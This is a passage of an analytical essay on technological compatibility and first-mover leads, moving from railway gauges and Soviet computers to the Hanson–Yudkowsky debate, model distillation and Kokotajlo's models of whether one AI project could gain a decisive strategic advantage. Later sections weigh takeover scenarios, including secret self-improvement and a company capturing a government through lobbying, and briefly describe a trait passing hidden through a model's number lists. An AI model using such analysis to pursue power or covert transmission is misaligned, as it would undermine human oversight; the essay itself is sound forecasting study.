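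Much of this variety in track gauges was accidental. American engineers visited the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the most advanced line of its day, and copied almost everything they saw there. Some of them thought the exact width did not matter, so they introduced four gauges that differed by at most three and a half inches. An Ohio company bought a locomotive left over from a canceled order, reportedly because the company's promoters liked the whistle, and built its track to fit. These engineers spread knowledge of steam railways while making the railways incompatible.

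In the 1850s, each change of railroad gauge delayed freight by a full day while workers moved it to another train, according to *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019). By the 1870s, the most common workaround was bogie exchange, in which a steam hoist lifted each car and workers swapped the wheeled frame underneath. The resulting mismatched cars damaged the track, had to run slowly and could tip over on curves.

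Most regions eventually converted to the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Without a change of gauge, a train starting at an average point on the network could reach 18 percent of it in 1865 and 90 percent by 1890.

The South, where about three-quarters of the track had a gauge of 5 feet, converted last. On May 31, 1886, its railways stopped their trains, and within 36 hours workers had narrowed 13,000 miles of track by three inches, bringing it close enough to the standard gauge for trains to cross between the networks. The companies belonged to a cartel, which helped them agree on a date and recover the cost.

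Gross compared rail and steamship traffic on 52 routes from the North. After Southern railways converted their gauge, they took business from ships on the shorter routes, but the cartel did not change its prices and total shipments had not noticeably grown by 1890. Southern railways had therefore lost business to ships because of the old gauge, but the South had not been cut off from Northern goods.

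A mismatch can last much longer where conversion is too expensive. Puffert, in *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History*, notes that differences in track gauge still burden trade at some national borders and within India and Australia. Engineers in those places know how to build railways in either gauge.

### Direct and alternating current

Thomas Edison's first central power station in New York, opened in 1882, supplied direct current at about 110 volts. The power that a wire wastes as heat is

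(P ÷ V)² × R,

where P is the power sent, V is the voltage and R is the wire's resistance. Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the loss to a hundredth. In the 1880s only alternating current could easily be raised to a high voltage for the journey and lowered again for the customer. Edison's stations could serve only customers within about a mile, while by 1896 an alternating-current line was carrying power more than 20 miles from Niagara Falls to Buffalo.

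Light bulbs worked on either direct or alternating current, but most motors did not, and neither kind of network could draw power directly from the other. Edison campaigned against alternating current as deadly. In 1892, however, his company merged with a rival that already made alternating-current equipment, and the new firm, General Electric, became one of the leading makers of it. Edison's choice of direct current therefore did not stop his successors from learning the other technology.

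An adapter called the rotary converter settled the contest between alternating and direct current. It turned alternating current into direct current, so utilities could supply their old districts from new power stations. Customers could switch when their equipment wore out, and the last ones in Manhattan kept direct current until 2007.

Japan's power grid is still split between two frequencies. In the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 hertz, while Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. When the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 shut down power stations in the east, converters could bring only about one gigawatt from the west, and the Tokyo region had rolling blackouts.

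### The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. The Soviet Union had several families of its own, which could not run one another's programs or IBM's. Soviet engineers could design good machines, such as Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s and performed about a million operations a second. But the country lacked software most of all. IBM had put about 5,000 person-years into the System/360's main operating system alone.

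The Soviet government decided at the end of 1967 to build a single family of computers, and by the end of 1969 it had chosen to copy the design of IBM's System/360. A machine with the same instruction set could run IBM's programs, which the Soviet Union could obtain without paying. Lebedev opposed the plan, and Bashir Rameev, another leading designer, wanted to work with the British company ICL instead.

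The first Soviet copies of the IBM System/360 appeared in the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM delivered the originals. By then IBM had moved on to the System/370. Soviet engineers could learn from IBM's manuals what each instruction had to do, but not how to manufacture reliable circuits and disk drives. The copies gave Soviet users a huge library of programs, but owners of older Soviet computers had to rewrite their software or keep the old machines running. Factories went on making one of the older designs, the BESM-6, until 1987.

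Incompatibility had cut Soviet users off from American programs, and the Soviet government removed that barrier by adopting IBM's design. Critics blame the decision for ending much original Soviet work and committing the country to a design that IBM kept changing. Defenders reply that the Soviet Union could never have written so much software itself. Even with IBM's design, the country remained behind, mainly because it could not manufacture components as well.

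### Japan's mobile phones

In 1993 the Japanese phone company NTT DoCoMo opened a digital network on a standard called PDC, which hardly any other country used. Most of the world later adopted the European standard, GSM, so Japanese phones did not work abroad and foreign phones did not work in Japan.

Mobile phone owners in Japan could use email and simple web pages from 1999, send photographs from 2000 and pay in shops from 2004, years before most people elsewhere. But Japanese manufacturers sold few phones abroad, and people in Japan began to call the domestic models Galápagos phones, after the islands whose animals evolved in isolation.

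The split ended when Japan abandoned its own standard, PDC. DoCoMo opened a network based on an international standard in 2001 and closed its PDC network in 2012. Japanese manufacturers still won few foreign customers, so PDC cannot have been their only problem. They had designed expensive phones to suit Japan's network operators, and Apple later took much of their home market too.

Ideas from these phones spread much more widely than the phones did. Japanese networks had popularized emoji, but each used its own codes, so a symbol sent to a rival network could arrive as the wrong one or not at all. Engineers at Google and Apple helped add emoji to Unicode, the international standard for text, in 2010.

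### The 2008 dispute

Railway engineers and phone designers can take what they know from one system to another, but an AI's knowledge is stored in the machine, in a form that may work only in that machine. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much this would matter.

Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. He argued that their thoughts are effectively in different languages, even if the AIs run identical code. They might begin to build a common vocabulary by looking at the same apple together, but this would be far harder for AIs with different designs. An AI could also change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code.

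As evidence, Yudkowsky pointed out that AI programmers at the time reused raw data, such as records of chess games, but almost never what another program had learned from the data. Cheaper computing would make it even easier to start again. He allowed that copies of one AI might be designed to share what they learned, and that superintelligent AIs would probably manage to translate.

Hanson replied in the post "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies usually start in many styles and then settle on one. Inventors had tried steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail before other designs became standard. Once a standard forms, competitors make small changes to it, and people who start from scratch seldom beat a group that pools its improvements. Hanson thought AI researchers shared so little because they cared more about writing papers than building real systems.

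He also expected AI to need a large stock of shared content. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right design.

### Shared designs, separate models

Hanson was right that designs would converge. Most leading language models are versions of the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. Other researchers have used it for images, sound and protein structure. A company that learns of a rival's improvement to the transformer can therefore usually apply it to its own models.

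*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better*, a retrospective on the debate, judges that Hanson was clearly right on this point but that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, because modern models don't need its database. These models learned mostly by predicting raw text, which is close to what Hanson had called fantasy. But people wrote most of that text, so Hanson was partly right about the need for human content.

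It is harder to say who was right about sharing what a model has learned. The retrospective again favors Hanson, because developers often adapt a trained network to new tasks or connect a language model to one that processes images. They can also average the parameters of two models (the numbers adjusted during training) to get a model with abilities from both.

Several commenters disagreed. Averaging two models generally works only if both began as copies of the same partly trained network. Otherwise, one network may detect fur with its 7th unit and the other with its 212th. The units in a layer have no natural order, so a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 equivalent arrangements, and averaging networks with unrelated arrangements usually produces nonsense. Another commenter pointed out that companies mostly train new models from scratch, discarding what the old ones learned.

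Yudkowsky was therefore largely right that knowledge is hard to move directly between unrelated models. But his conclusion about leads does not follow, because developers have found a way around this difficulty.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the version that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student sees the probability that the teacher gives to each possible answer. Training reduces

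−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer i and qᵢ is the student's. Suppose the teacher thinks a blurry photograph is 90 percent likely to show a wolf and 10 percent likely to show a dog. A student that gives each answer 50 percent scores 0.69. One that matches the teacher scores 0.33, the lowest possible. The student also learns that wolves look somewhat like dogs, which the label "wolf" alone would not have taught it.

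Companies that sell access to a language model often show only its text, but developers can still train another model on that text. The two models don't need the same design, because both can process ordinary language.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model, R1, to help produce about 800,000 training examples. It then used these examples to train models made by Alibaba and Meta. After this training, one of the Alibaba models solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model by trial and error, without R1's examples, the model solved 47 percent.

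Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, does not transfer all of the original model's abilities. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers reproduced its confident style but little of its factual accuracy. A company can also limit what others copy by hiding its model's reasoning and showing only the final answers. Distillation gives a follower examples of what the leader's current model can do, but not the methods for building the next one.

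Leading companies still see distillation as a threat. In early 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Companies usually defend against distillation by blocking such accounts and limiting what their models' outputs reveal. An unusual design would not help, because a model can be trained on another model's outputs without any knowledge of how that model is designed.

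One experiment did find something like Yudkowsky's private languages. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, but usually only if both had started from the same base model. Some of what a model has learned can therefore pass through its outputs to models with the same base but usually not to others, though facts and worked solutions in plain language don't have this limit.

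### Whether different networks learn similar representations

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. Two networks may use different numbers and still arrange their inputs in the same way, just as two maps can show the same towns even if one is upside down. If representations are alike in this sense, translation between AIs should be easier than Yudkowsky expected.

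In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that neural networks are becoming more alike as they improve, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the supposed end point of this convergence as an ideal representation of the world's statistical structure.

Huh and colleagues tested this by comparing neighbors in a set of 1,024 captioned photographs. For each photograph, they found the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it. They then found the ten captions that a language model placed closest to its caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten photographs. Unrelated networks would agree on about 1 percent (10 ÷ 1,023). The best language models reached about 16 percent, which is far above chance, but the researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether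 16 percent indicated strong or weak similarity.

Later tests support a narrower claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width. Larger networks represent each test item with a longer list of numbers, which increases chance similarity on many measures when the number of items is fixed. The other cause is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks provide 144 chances for a lucky match, while two 48-layer networks provide 2,304.

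To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the pairs no longer matched, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. The networks still seemed to place some of the same items close together, but the distances between items did not match.

The similarity may also be limited to the early stages of processing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They were most alike in how they processed their inputs, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. On one common measure of similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, which suggests that some of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design and that training makes models more different. But Gröger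 and colleagues found that width inflates measures of this kind, so the raw scores are hard to interpret.

Model stitching is a more practical test. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checks whether the combination works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls it a rigorous test of whether two networks' representations are interchangeable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the networks are converging toward.

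This evidence makes it less likely that AIs' thoughts are as foreign to one another as Yudkowsky supposed, but it does not show that one model can read another's. It also matters less for technological leads than distillation does, because a rival can study a model's representations only if it has the parameters, either because the owner released them for anyone to download and run or because someone stole them.

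### Nvidia's chips and Huawei's

The largest split in AI today is between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, which need different software. Most developers use Nvidia's chips and its programming platform, CUDA. Chinese companies increasingly use Huawei's because American export controls have restricted China's access to Nvidia's best chips.

A trained model can run on either Nvidia's or Huawei's chips, because its parameters are only numbers and both chips can do the arithmetic. But the chips store and move data differently, so a program moved from one to the other without being adapted loses much of its performance. Developers had tuned most of the software for running large models to Nvidia's CUDA platform, and adapting it to Huawei's chips took a long time and brought slow returns, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026),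 an article in the state-run Global Times.

On October 20, 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the system it uses to run its models for customers, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026)). In early December it added the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that these chips already handle a substantial part of the model's traffic. Over two hours, the typical wait for the first token (a word or part of a word) was 277 milliseconds, and each reply then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

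Those speeds depend heavily on reusing earlier computation. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed 97.2 percent of the input, leaving about 2,700 new tokens per request, according to *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) in 科技日报, China's official science and technology newspaper. The figures are DeepSeek's own, and they do not compare the two companies' chips on the same work.

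DeepSeek also kept some parts of the system private, including the software that stores this earlier work across many machines. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher quoted in the same article, still thinks outside teams can save much of the effort of working out how to use Huawei's chips well. Zhong adds that shared software interfaces could make it cheaper to move models between different Chinese chips.

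Software for running a finished model is easier to adapt than software for training a new one, because a finished model's parameters no longer change. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Even perfect software would not give China more chips, and its gap in computing capacity is still large. But if Huawei's chips can serve more of DeepSeek's customers, the company can use more of its Nvidia chips to develop new models.

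## Whether first movers have gained less with each transition

Hanson doubted that one AI project could leave the rest behind, partly because he expected developers to learn from one another, but mainly because of a historical pattern. A few past inventions had sharply raised the rate of growth, and each seemed to have given its first users a smaller advantage than the one before. If AI is the next such invention, its first developers should gain a moderate advantage.

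This is an outside view, a forecast based on similar past cases rather than the details of the current one. Hanson thought people trust detailed stories about the future too much, because errors build up with each step.

### The four transitions

Hanson chose his cases by their effect on growth. In *Meta is Max* (2008), he argued that most progress comes from a vast number of small improvements, so even computers and atomic bombs barely changed world growth. But he counted four innovations that each made growth at least 60 times faster. The first farmers were not much better at getting food than their immediate ancestors, but they improved much faster.

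| Transition | Began about | Doubling time afterward | First movers' gain, by Hanson's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal life | 600 million years ago | 30 million years (largest brain size) | One tiny lineage came to dominate life's metabolism |
| Humans | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years (population) | Almost complete displacement of others |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years (population) | 20 to 50 percent of the later population where farmers moved in |
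| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years (economy) | Less than 2.5 times as many descendants, relative to others |

*Outside View of Singularity* offers three explanations for the decline in first movers' gains. One is that the economy now doubles in fewer generations. Suppose first movers keep their advantage for one doubling time and increase by 1 percent more than their rivals in each 25-year generation. Early humans had 10,000 generations per doubling, enough to replace everyone else. Farmers had 40, enough to gain about 49 percent on their rivals. In an industrial economy that doubles every 15 years, first movers gain less than 1 percent.

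Hanson admitted that this explanation depends on how long a generation lasts. It could fail completely for software. If the economy doubled every two weeks and a program could copy itself every hour, each doubling would span 336 generations, over eight times as many as the farmers had.

He had more confidence in the other two explanations. When groups can't share information, a new idea spreads only if the people who have it displace those who don't, but better communication lets other groups copy it and survive. Groups that depend on one another for trade and knowledge also find it harder to displace one another.

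### Checking the gains

The oldest case fits the pattern poorly. *History of Transition Inequality* attributes the success of multicellular life to one small lineage, but animals, land plants, fungi and several kinds of algae became multicellular independently. Multicellular life also never eliminated single-celled life, and still depends on it.

For the transition to humans, Hanson cited the later waves of migrants from Africa, who almost completely displaced the earlier ones. DNA evidence has since confirmed this, but the displacement came nearly 2 million years after the transition in his table. The displaced Neanderthals also had large brains and descended from the same early humans as the migrants, so both groups were heirs of the first movers. Hanson also mentioned that groups of about seventy people seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas, but these lands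 were empty, so the founders displaced nobody.

Hanson's estimate for farming was too low, at least for Europe, where geneticists using ancient DNA now put the farmers' share of ancestry at 70 percent or more across most regions. In 2008 they had to work mostly from the DNA of living people, whose farmer ancestry later migrations had diluted. But people in China, Mexico, the Andes and elsewhere invented farming independently, so no single group of first farmers could take over the world.

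Hanson's estimate for industry contains a small error. He put Western Europe's share of world population at 18 percent in 1500 and thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from the Western Europeans of that time. The most they could have gained is therefore 50 ÷ 18, or about 2.8 times, not 2.5. Maddison's figures in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) put Western Europe's population in 1500 at 57 million, only about 13 percent of the world total, which would raise the limit to 3.8.

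The true gain was probably far below either limit. Counting everyone with at least one Western European ancestor would exaggerate it, so shares of ancestry are a better measure. *Post-1500 Population Flows and the Long Run Determinants of Economic Growth* (Putterman and Weil, 2008) estimated where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. About 98 percent of the ancestors of today's Indians lived in India, according to VoxEU, and the populations of Europe and Asia are almost entirely indigenous. Western Europeans therefore multiplied abroad mainly in the Americas and Australasia.

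A rough calculation for 2001 starts with about 370 million people of local descent in Western Europe. Suppose that 65 percent of the ancestry of the 340 million people in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand was Western European, and 45 percent of that of the 531 million in Latin America. In millions, the total is

370 + 0.65 × 340 + 0.45 × 531 ≈ 830.

This is about 13.5 percent of the world's population, almost the same share as in 1500. Changing both assumed percentages by ten points gives a gain of between 0.9 and 1.1 times. Under the same assumptions, the share was about 21 percent in 1913, so Western Europeans gained for a while but lost that gain as modern medicine and farming spread and other populations grew faster.

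Industry produced only part of even the temporary gain, because the count begins about 250 years before the Industrial Revolution. The OECD's *The World Economy* lists the conquest or settlement of fertile, thinly populated land as a source of growth, along with trade and new technology.

The corrected figure for industry fits Hanson's pattern better than his own did. But the same population data undermine his claim that Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, which he offers as an example of interdependence. Between 1700 and 1913, Britain's population grew 5.3-fold, compared with 3.2-fold for Western Europe as a whole and 1.9-fold for France. Britain also sent millions of emigrants overseas. The British figures include Ireland, where much of the early growth had more to do with potato farming than with industrialization. Hanson's example works better for income, because Britain's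 neighbors did catch up on that measure.

### Descendants, income and power

The number of descendants is a poor measure of what a group gained from industry, because people in rich countries began to have fewer children. By that measure, a family that used its new wealth to educate two children instead of raising six would count as a failure.

The first movers in industry, Western Europe and the countries its emigrants settled, had more than six times the income per person of the rest of the world by 1913, according to the OECD. Nobody can make the same comparison for the first farmers, who may have eaten worse than the foragers they replaced.

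A commenter on Hanson's post argued that power mattered more than descendants. The historian David Fieldhouse estimated that Europeans and their descendants controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914. No group of early farmers controlled a comparable share. By this measure, first movers gained more from industry than from farming, although most of the colonies became independent within a few decades of the Second World War.

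Counting descendants also makes old transitions look more unequal than recent ones, because most lineages eventually die out by chance. Hanson had described this effect himself in *Natural Genocide* (2008). If a war or drought kills half the people in one half of a region, and people from the other half replace them, a family living entirely on one side has an equal chance of growing or shrinking by half. Its expected size stays the same, but after one good event and one bad one, it is 75 percent of its original size (1.5 × 0.5).

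Most families are spread across both sides, so Hanson assumed a weaker effect, in which ten such events halve the typical lineage. A hundred events then reduce it to about a thousandth, and a lineage that began with a thousand people has probably disappeared. Everyone alive afterward descends from the few lineages that survive, even if those lineages had no advantage. For the same reason, all living people inherit their mitochondrial DNA from one woman, who lived more than 100,000 years ago and need not have had any advantage over her neighbors.

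Hanson meant to measure how much inequality new ways of growing had caused beyond this effect of chance. But he did not subtract the effect from his estimates, and it is largest for the oldest transitions.

### What four cases can show

Four cases are too few to establish a trend. If the gains had nothing to do with the order of the transitions, there would still be a 1 in 24 chance that each gain was smaller than the one before. Without the doubtful case of multicellular life, the chance is 1 in 6.

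Hanson's list of transitions has also changed. It began with animal brains in one post and with multicellular life in another. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022) lists natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. He consistently counted only innovations that raised the overall growth rate, so he left out sex, language, writing and computers, which apparently had not. But he applied this rule to sparse data after the outcomes were known.

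As Hanson noted in 2008, that rule also excludes "predatory" innovations, which mainly let one group gain at others' expense. These are some of the most relevant cases for judging whether an invention could let its owners dominate everyone else, so weapons belong in the comparison too, whether or not they made the world richer.

The way we identify first movers adds another bias. We know that industry began in Britain, regardless of who gained from it later. For the older transitions, we know mostly about the groups that left descendants. Some early groups, such as the early Europeans of Ranis, left none that we know of. If other early groups had the decisive human innovation and vanished, the estimate omits them and makes first movers look more successful than they were.

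The industrial transition may also be unfinished. Farming took thousands of years to spread across Europe, so an observer 250 years after it began would have seen only a tiny gain for the first farmers. But the world economy has doubled many times since 1800, so in Hanson's terms the industrial transition is older than its age in years suggests.

During the debate, Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth rates would not continue roughly as before. In his 2022 post, he added a reason to expect smaller gains for first movers. All four transitions seem to have come from better ways of spreading innovations, and if the next one does too, it should help followers. But a reader replied that natural selection and culture also create innovations, since organisms and people introduce variations as they copy. Hanson was least certain about the cause of industrial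 growth.

### Replicators and human brains

Yudkowsky thought Hanson had chosen the wrong precedents. He expected a self-improving AI to resemble the two events that he thought had changed how complex things arise.

One transition was the appearance of the first replicator, the molecule or set of molecules from which all known life descends. Before it, improvements could not accumulate. A star that burned for an unusually long time, for example, did not make later stars burn longer. The replicator made copies of itself, some with errors, and a few of these errors made better replicators, which then produced variations of their own. Everything alive today inherited the improvements that accumulated this way.

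The other event was the appearance of human brains. In a dialogue written for the debate, Yudkowsky imagined a skeptic who has seen all of evolution but no civilization. The skeptic argues that chimpanzees share 95 percent of the hominids' genes, so they should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. Hominids should also gain by trading with chimpanzees even if the chimpanzees are worse at everything. The argument sounds like sensible economics, but its forecast for the chimpanzees would have been disastrously wrong.

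Hanson replied that useful genes can rarely cross from one species to another, so the innovations behind human brains could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, inventions have also spread by imitation. He asked what barrier would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching the others. Yudkowsky answered that the discoveries would be improvements to the AI's own mind, which people could not install in their brains.

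This answer is stronger for a contest between AIs and humans than for one between AI projects, because AI companies can usually apply one another's improvements, while chimpanzees could not copy a human brain. The first replicator is even weaker evidence about leads, because it had no known rivals. It shows how much a new process can change, but not what happens when several competitors have nearly the same one.

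### Choosing the comparison

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". A reference class is the set of past cases used to make a forecast. We should expect faster, widely shared growth if self-improving AI belongs with farming and industry, but one winner if it belongs with the origin of life. Another writer had grouped it with past beliefs that a new world was coming. By his count, those beliefs had always been wrong, so he expected nothing to happen.

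Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for some forecasts. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was when they said they usually finished. A student's record is a good guide because each essay is much like the last, but farming and AI are much less alike. For something so new, he preferred to reason about causes and draw only loose conclusions, a method he called the weak inside view. In *The Weak Inside View*, he argued that progress should speed up if researchers think a million times faster, whatever the historical trend.

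Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection. He thought the two methods differed in degree, and that the important question was how well others had tested each side's concepts. Economists had spent decades using theirs to study growth, whereas Yudkowsky had devised many of his himself.

*The Outside View isn't magic* suggests looking for a model with enough variables and data that the choice of reference class no longer matters. Hanson's explanations are a start toward such a model. For example, if first movers gain less because others can copy them, we can examine how easily others could copy AI without deciding whether AI is more like farming or the origin of life.

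### Engelbart's team

Hanson also looked for a small group that had tried to pull ahead by improving its own tools. He imagined a company called UberTool, which keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to make better ones, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Engelbart's team, which did not displace anybody.

Yudkowsky explained the failure by comparing self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others, and k is the average number of further splits that each one causes. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have died out. For tools, let k be the size of the next improvement that each improvement makes possible, as a fraction of its own size. If k is below 1, an initial gain of b adds up to

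b + bk + bk² + … = b ÷ (1 − k).

A 10 percent gain therefore grows to about 11 percent with a k of 0.1 and to 100 percent with a k of 0.9. With a k of 1 or more, the gain has no limit in this simple model.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's k was very low. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of writing is typing and rearranging text, an expected gain of 20 percent would be only 2 percent. Engelbart's team also depended on outsiders for nearly all its progress. If a group makes 1 percent of the advances it uses, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent.

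Engelbart's failure is consistent with both Hanson's view, which emphasizes a large community of inventors, and Yudkowsky's, which emphasizes the work that tools could not do. It is also a poor test of secrecy, because Engelbart showed his tools in public and never tried to get ahead of the rest of the world. The two views would lead to different predictions for a team whose tools could do most of its research.

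### Craftsmen, countries and continents

In Hanson's industrial case, the gains differed for individuals, countries and continents. No blacksmith or mill owner used a steam engine to take over the world. Britain became the richest and most powerful country for a time, but its neighbors soon industrialized too. Europe as a whole dominated most other continents. The same invention can therefore support a forecast of ordinary profits, a temporary lead or world domination, depending on whether an AI company most resembles a mill owner, Britain or Europe.

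Craftsmen depended on others for iron, coal, customers and trained workers, and the law stopped them from seizing a rival's workshop. Countries had armies, but in Western Europe they also traded, copied machines and hired one another's engineers. The isolation of the Americas helps explain why Europeans conquered them, but Africa and Asia had traded with Europe for centuries, and Europeans still conquered much of both. Contact alone did not protect people who were behind and could not build the weapons themselves.

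Today's leading AI companies are more like craftsmen, who depend on trade, than like isolated continents. They buy chips from the same few suppliers, recruit one another's staff and operate under governments that could stop them by force. If a company's own AI replaced the outside researchers and suppliers it now needs, the company could keep improving without trading, and its rivals would have fewer chances to learn from it.

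## Whether a lead grows or shrinks when progress speeds up

If a company's AI could do most of its research, the company might make a year's progress in a month. Its rivals would have less time to copy each advance before the next one replaced it. But if AI sped up the rivals' work too, they could copy each advance faster. Researchers who have modeled this race reach different conclusions, mainly because they disagree about how much of the leader's progress everyone else can use.

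### A 30-year lead in the industrial era

Paul Christiano expected the arrival of advanced AI to be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded from this that no single project could take over the world, because sudden jumps are rare, one project can hardly invent more than everyone else combined, and weaker rivals can join forces. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast but still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

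Kokotajlo compared states using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90 percent of the time. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful state would have been at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. As evidence, he pointed out that new warships and aircraft easily beat those of the previous generation, and that small, advanced countries had conquered huge empires. He thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. One reader objected that Germany in 1939 depended on foreign trade that did not exist in 1910. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its own economy collapsed, then used the industry there. The reader answered that the Europe of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel for German tanks,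 and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right.

If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead should be enough if AI makes progress 10 times faster, and a 0.3-year lead if it makes progress 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that a lead of about a year was normal for technology projects, so the leading AI project might already be far enough ahead.

He also explained how one project could stay ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world. Suppose all projects can use 1,000 published ideas, and the leader has 100 private ones while its closest rival has 10. The leader then has 1,100 ideas to work with and the rival has 1,010, even if outsiders produce most of the new ideas each year. If having more ideas helps a project find new ones, the leader's private stock grows faster than the rival's.

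This depends on keeping secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly, because people would still do both at human speed. He also thought a project could survive for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government, without selling anything that rivals could copy. In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. Most of that range falls short of the 30 years that his argument requires.

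### A lead of 90 ideas

In January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

A project with 100 private ideas is 90 ahead of one with 10. If the follower gains 30 ideas a year, it needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the follower gains 300 ideas a year and needs only 0.3 years. The leader is still 90 ideas ahead, but its lead in time has shrunk by nine-tenths.

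Faster progress also reduces how many years ahead a project must be to dominate, but this helps only if the leader keeps its lead in years while everyone speeds up. If dominating takes a lead of 900 ideas, a project must be 30 years ahead at 30 ideas a year, but only three years ahead at 300 a year. A leader that is 90 ideas ahead has a tenth of the lead it needs at either rate.

Whether a lead survives faster progress depends on how much of that progress is private. Kokotajlo compared two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If both projects instead get 90 percent of their new ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

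Suppose that after the speedup, public research provides 270 ideas a year. The leader finds another 30, which it keeps secret, and the follower finds none. A three-year lead now means being 810 ideas ahead (3 × 270). The leader starts 90 ideas ahead and gains 30 a year, so it needs 24 years to be three years ahead again, and the takeoff would be long over by then. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

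In Kokotajlo's model, the share of new ideas available to everyone therefore determines the outcome. He still thought a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. He also listed forces that might help the company, such as the talent, investment and user data a known leader attracts, or regulations it persuades a government to impose on competitors. But he now thought these forces would have to be very strong to offset the automatic loss.

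### States and firms

Christiano had always thought that whether a lead grows depends on who holds it. He agreed that a major power could pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he did not expect a company to do the same.

His reason was that secrecy costs money. A company that sells its inventions, or access to them, can spend the income on more research and computing power. One that keeps them secret must rely on outside funding while its competitors grow. If its inventions were good enough to take over the world, he argued, it could have become just as powerful by selling products. A company with more computing power than everyone else combined would also need a large share of the world's spending, which would make it more like a coalition of states than a project.

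Kokotajlo first replied that investors often support unprofitable projects for years, but later accepted that this is harder in a very fast-growing economy. If world output doubles every year, a backer whose wealth stays the same has only an eighth of its original share of the world economy after three years. A government can avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy to fund a secret project.

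Size matters for the 30-year figure too, because Kokotajlo based it on great powers. As one reader noted, a project with a budget of a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy. It would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world, while a country with an eighth of world output needs about three doublings. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés had also started with a tiny share of Mexico's resources. He imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and political activism rather than fighting it.

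### A country that outgrows the world

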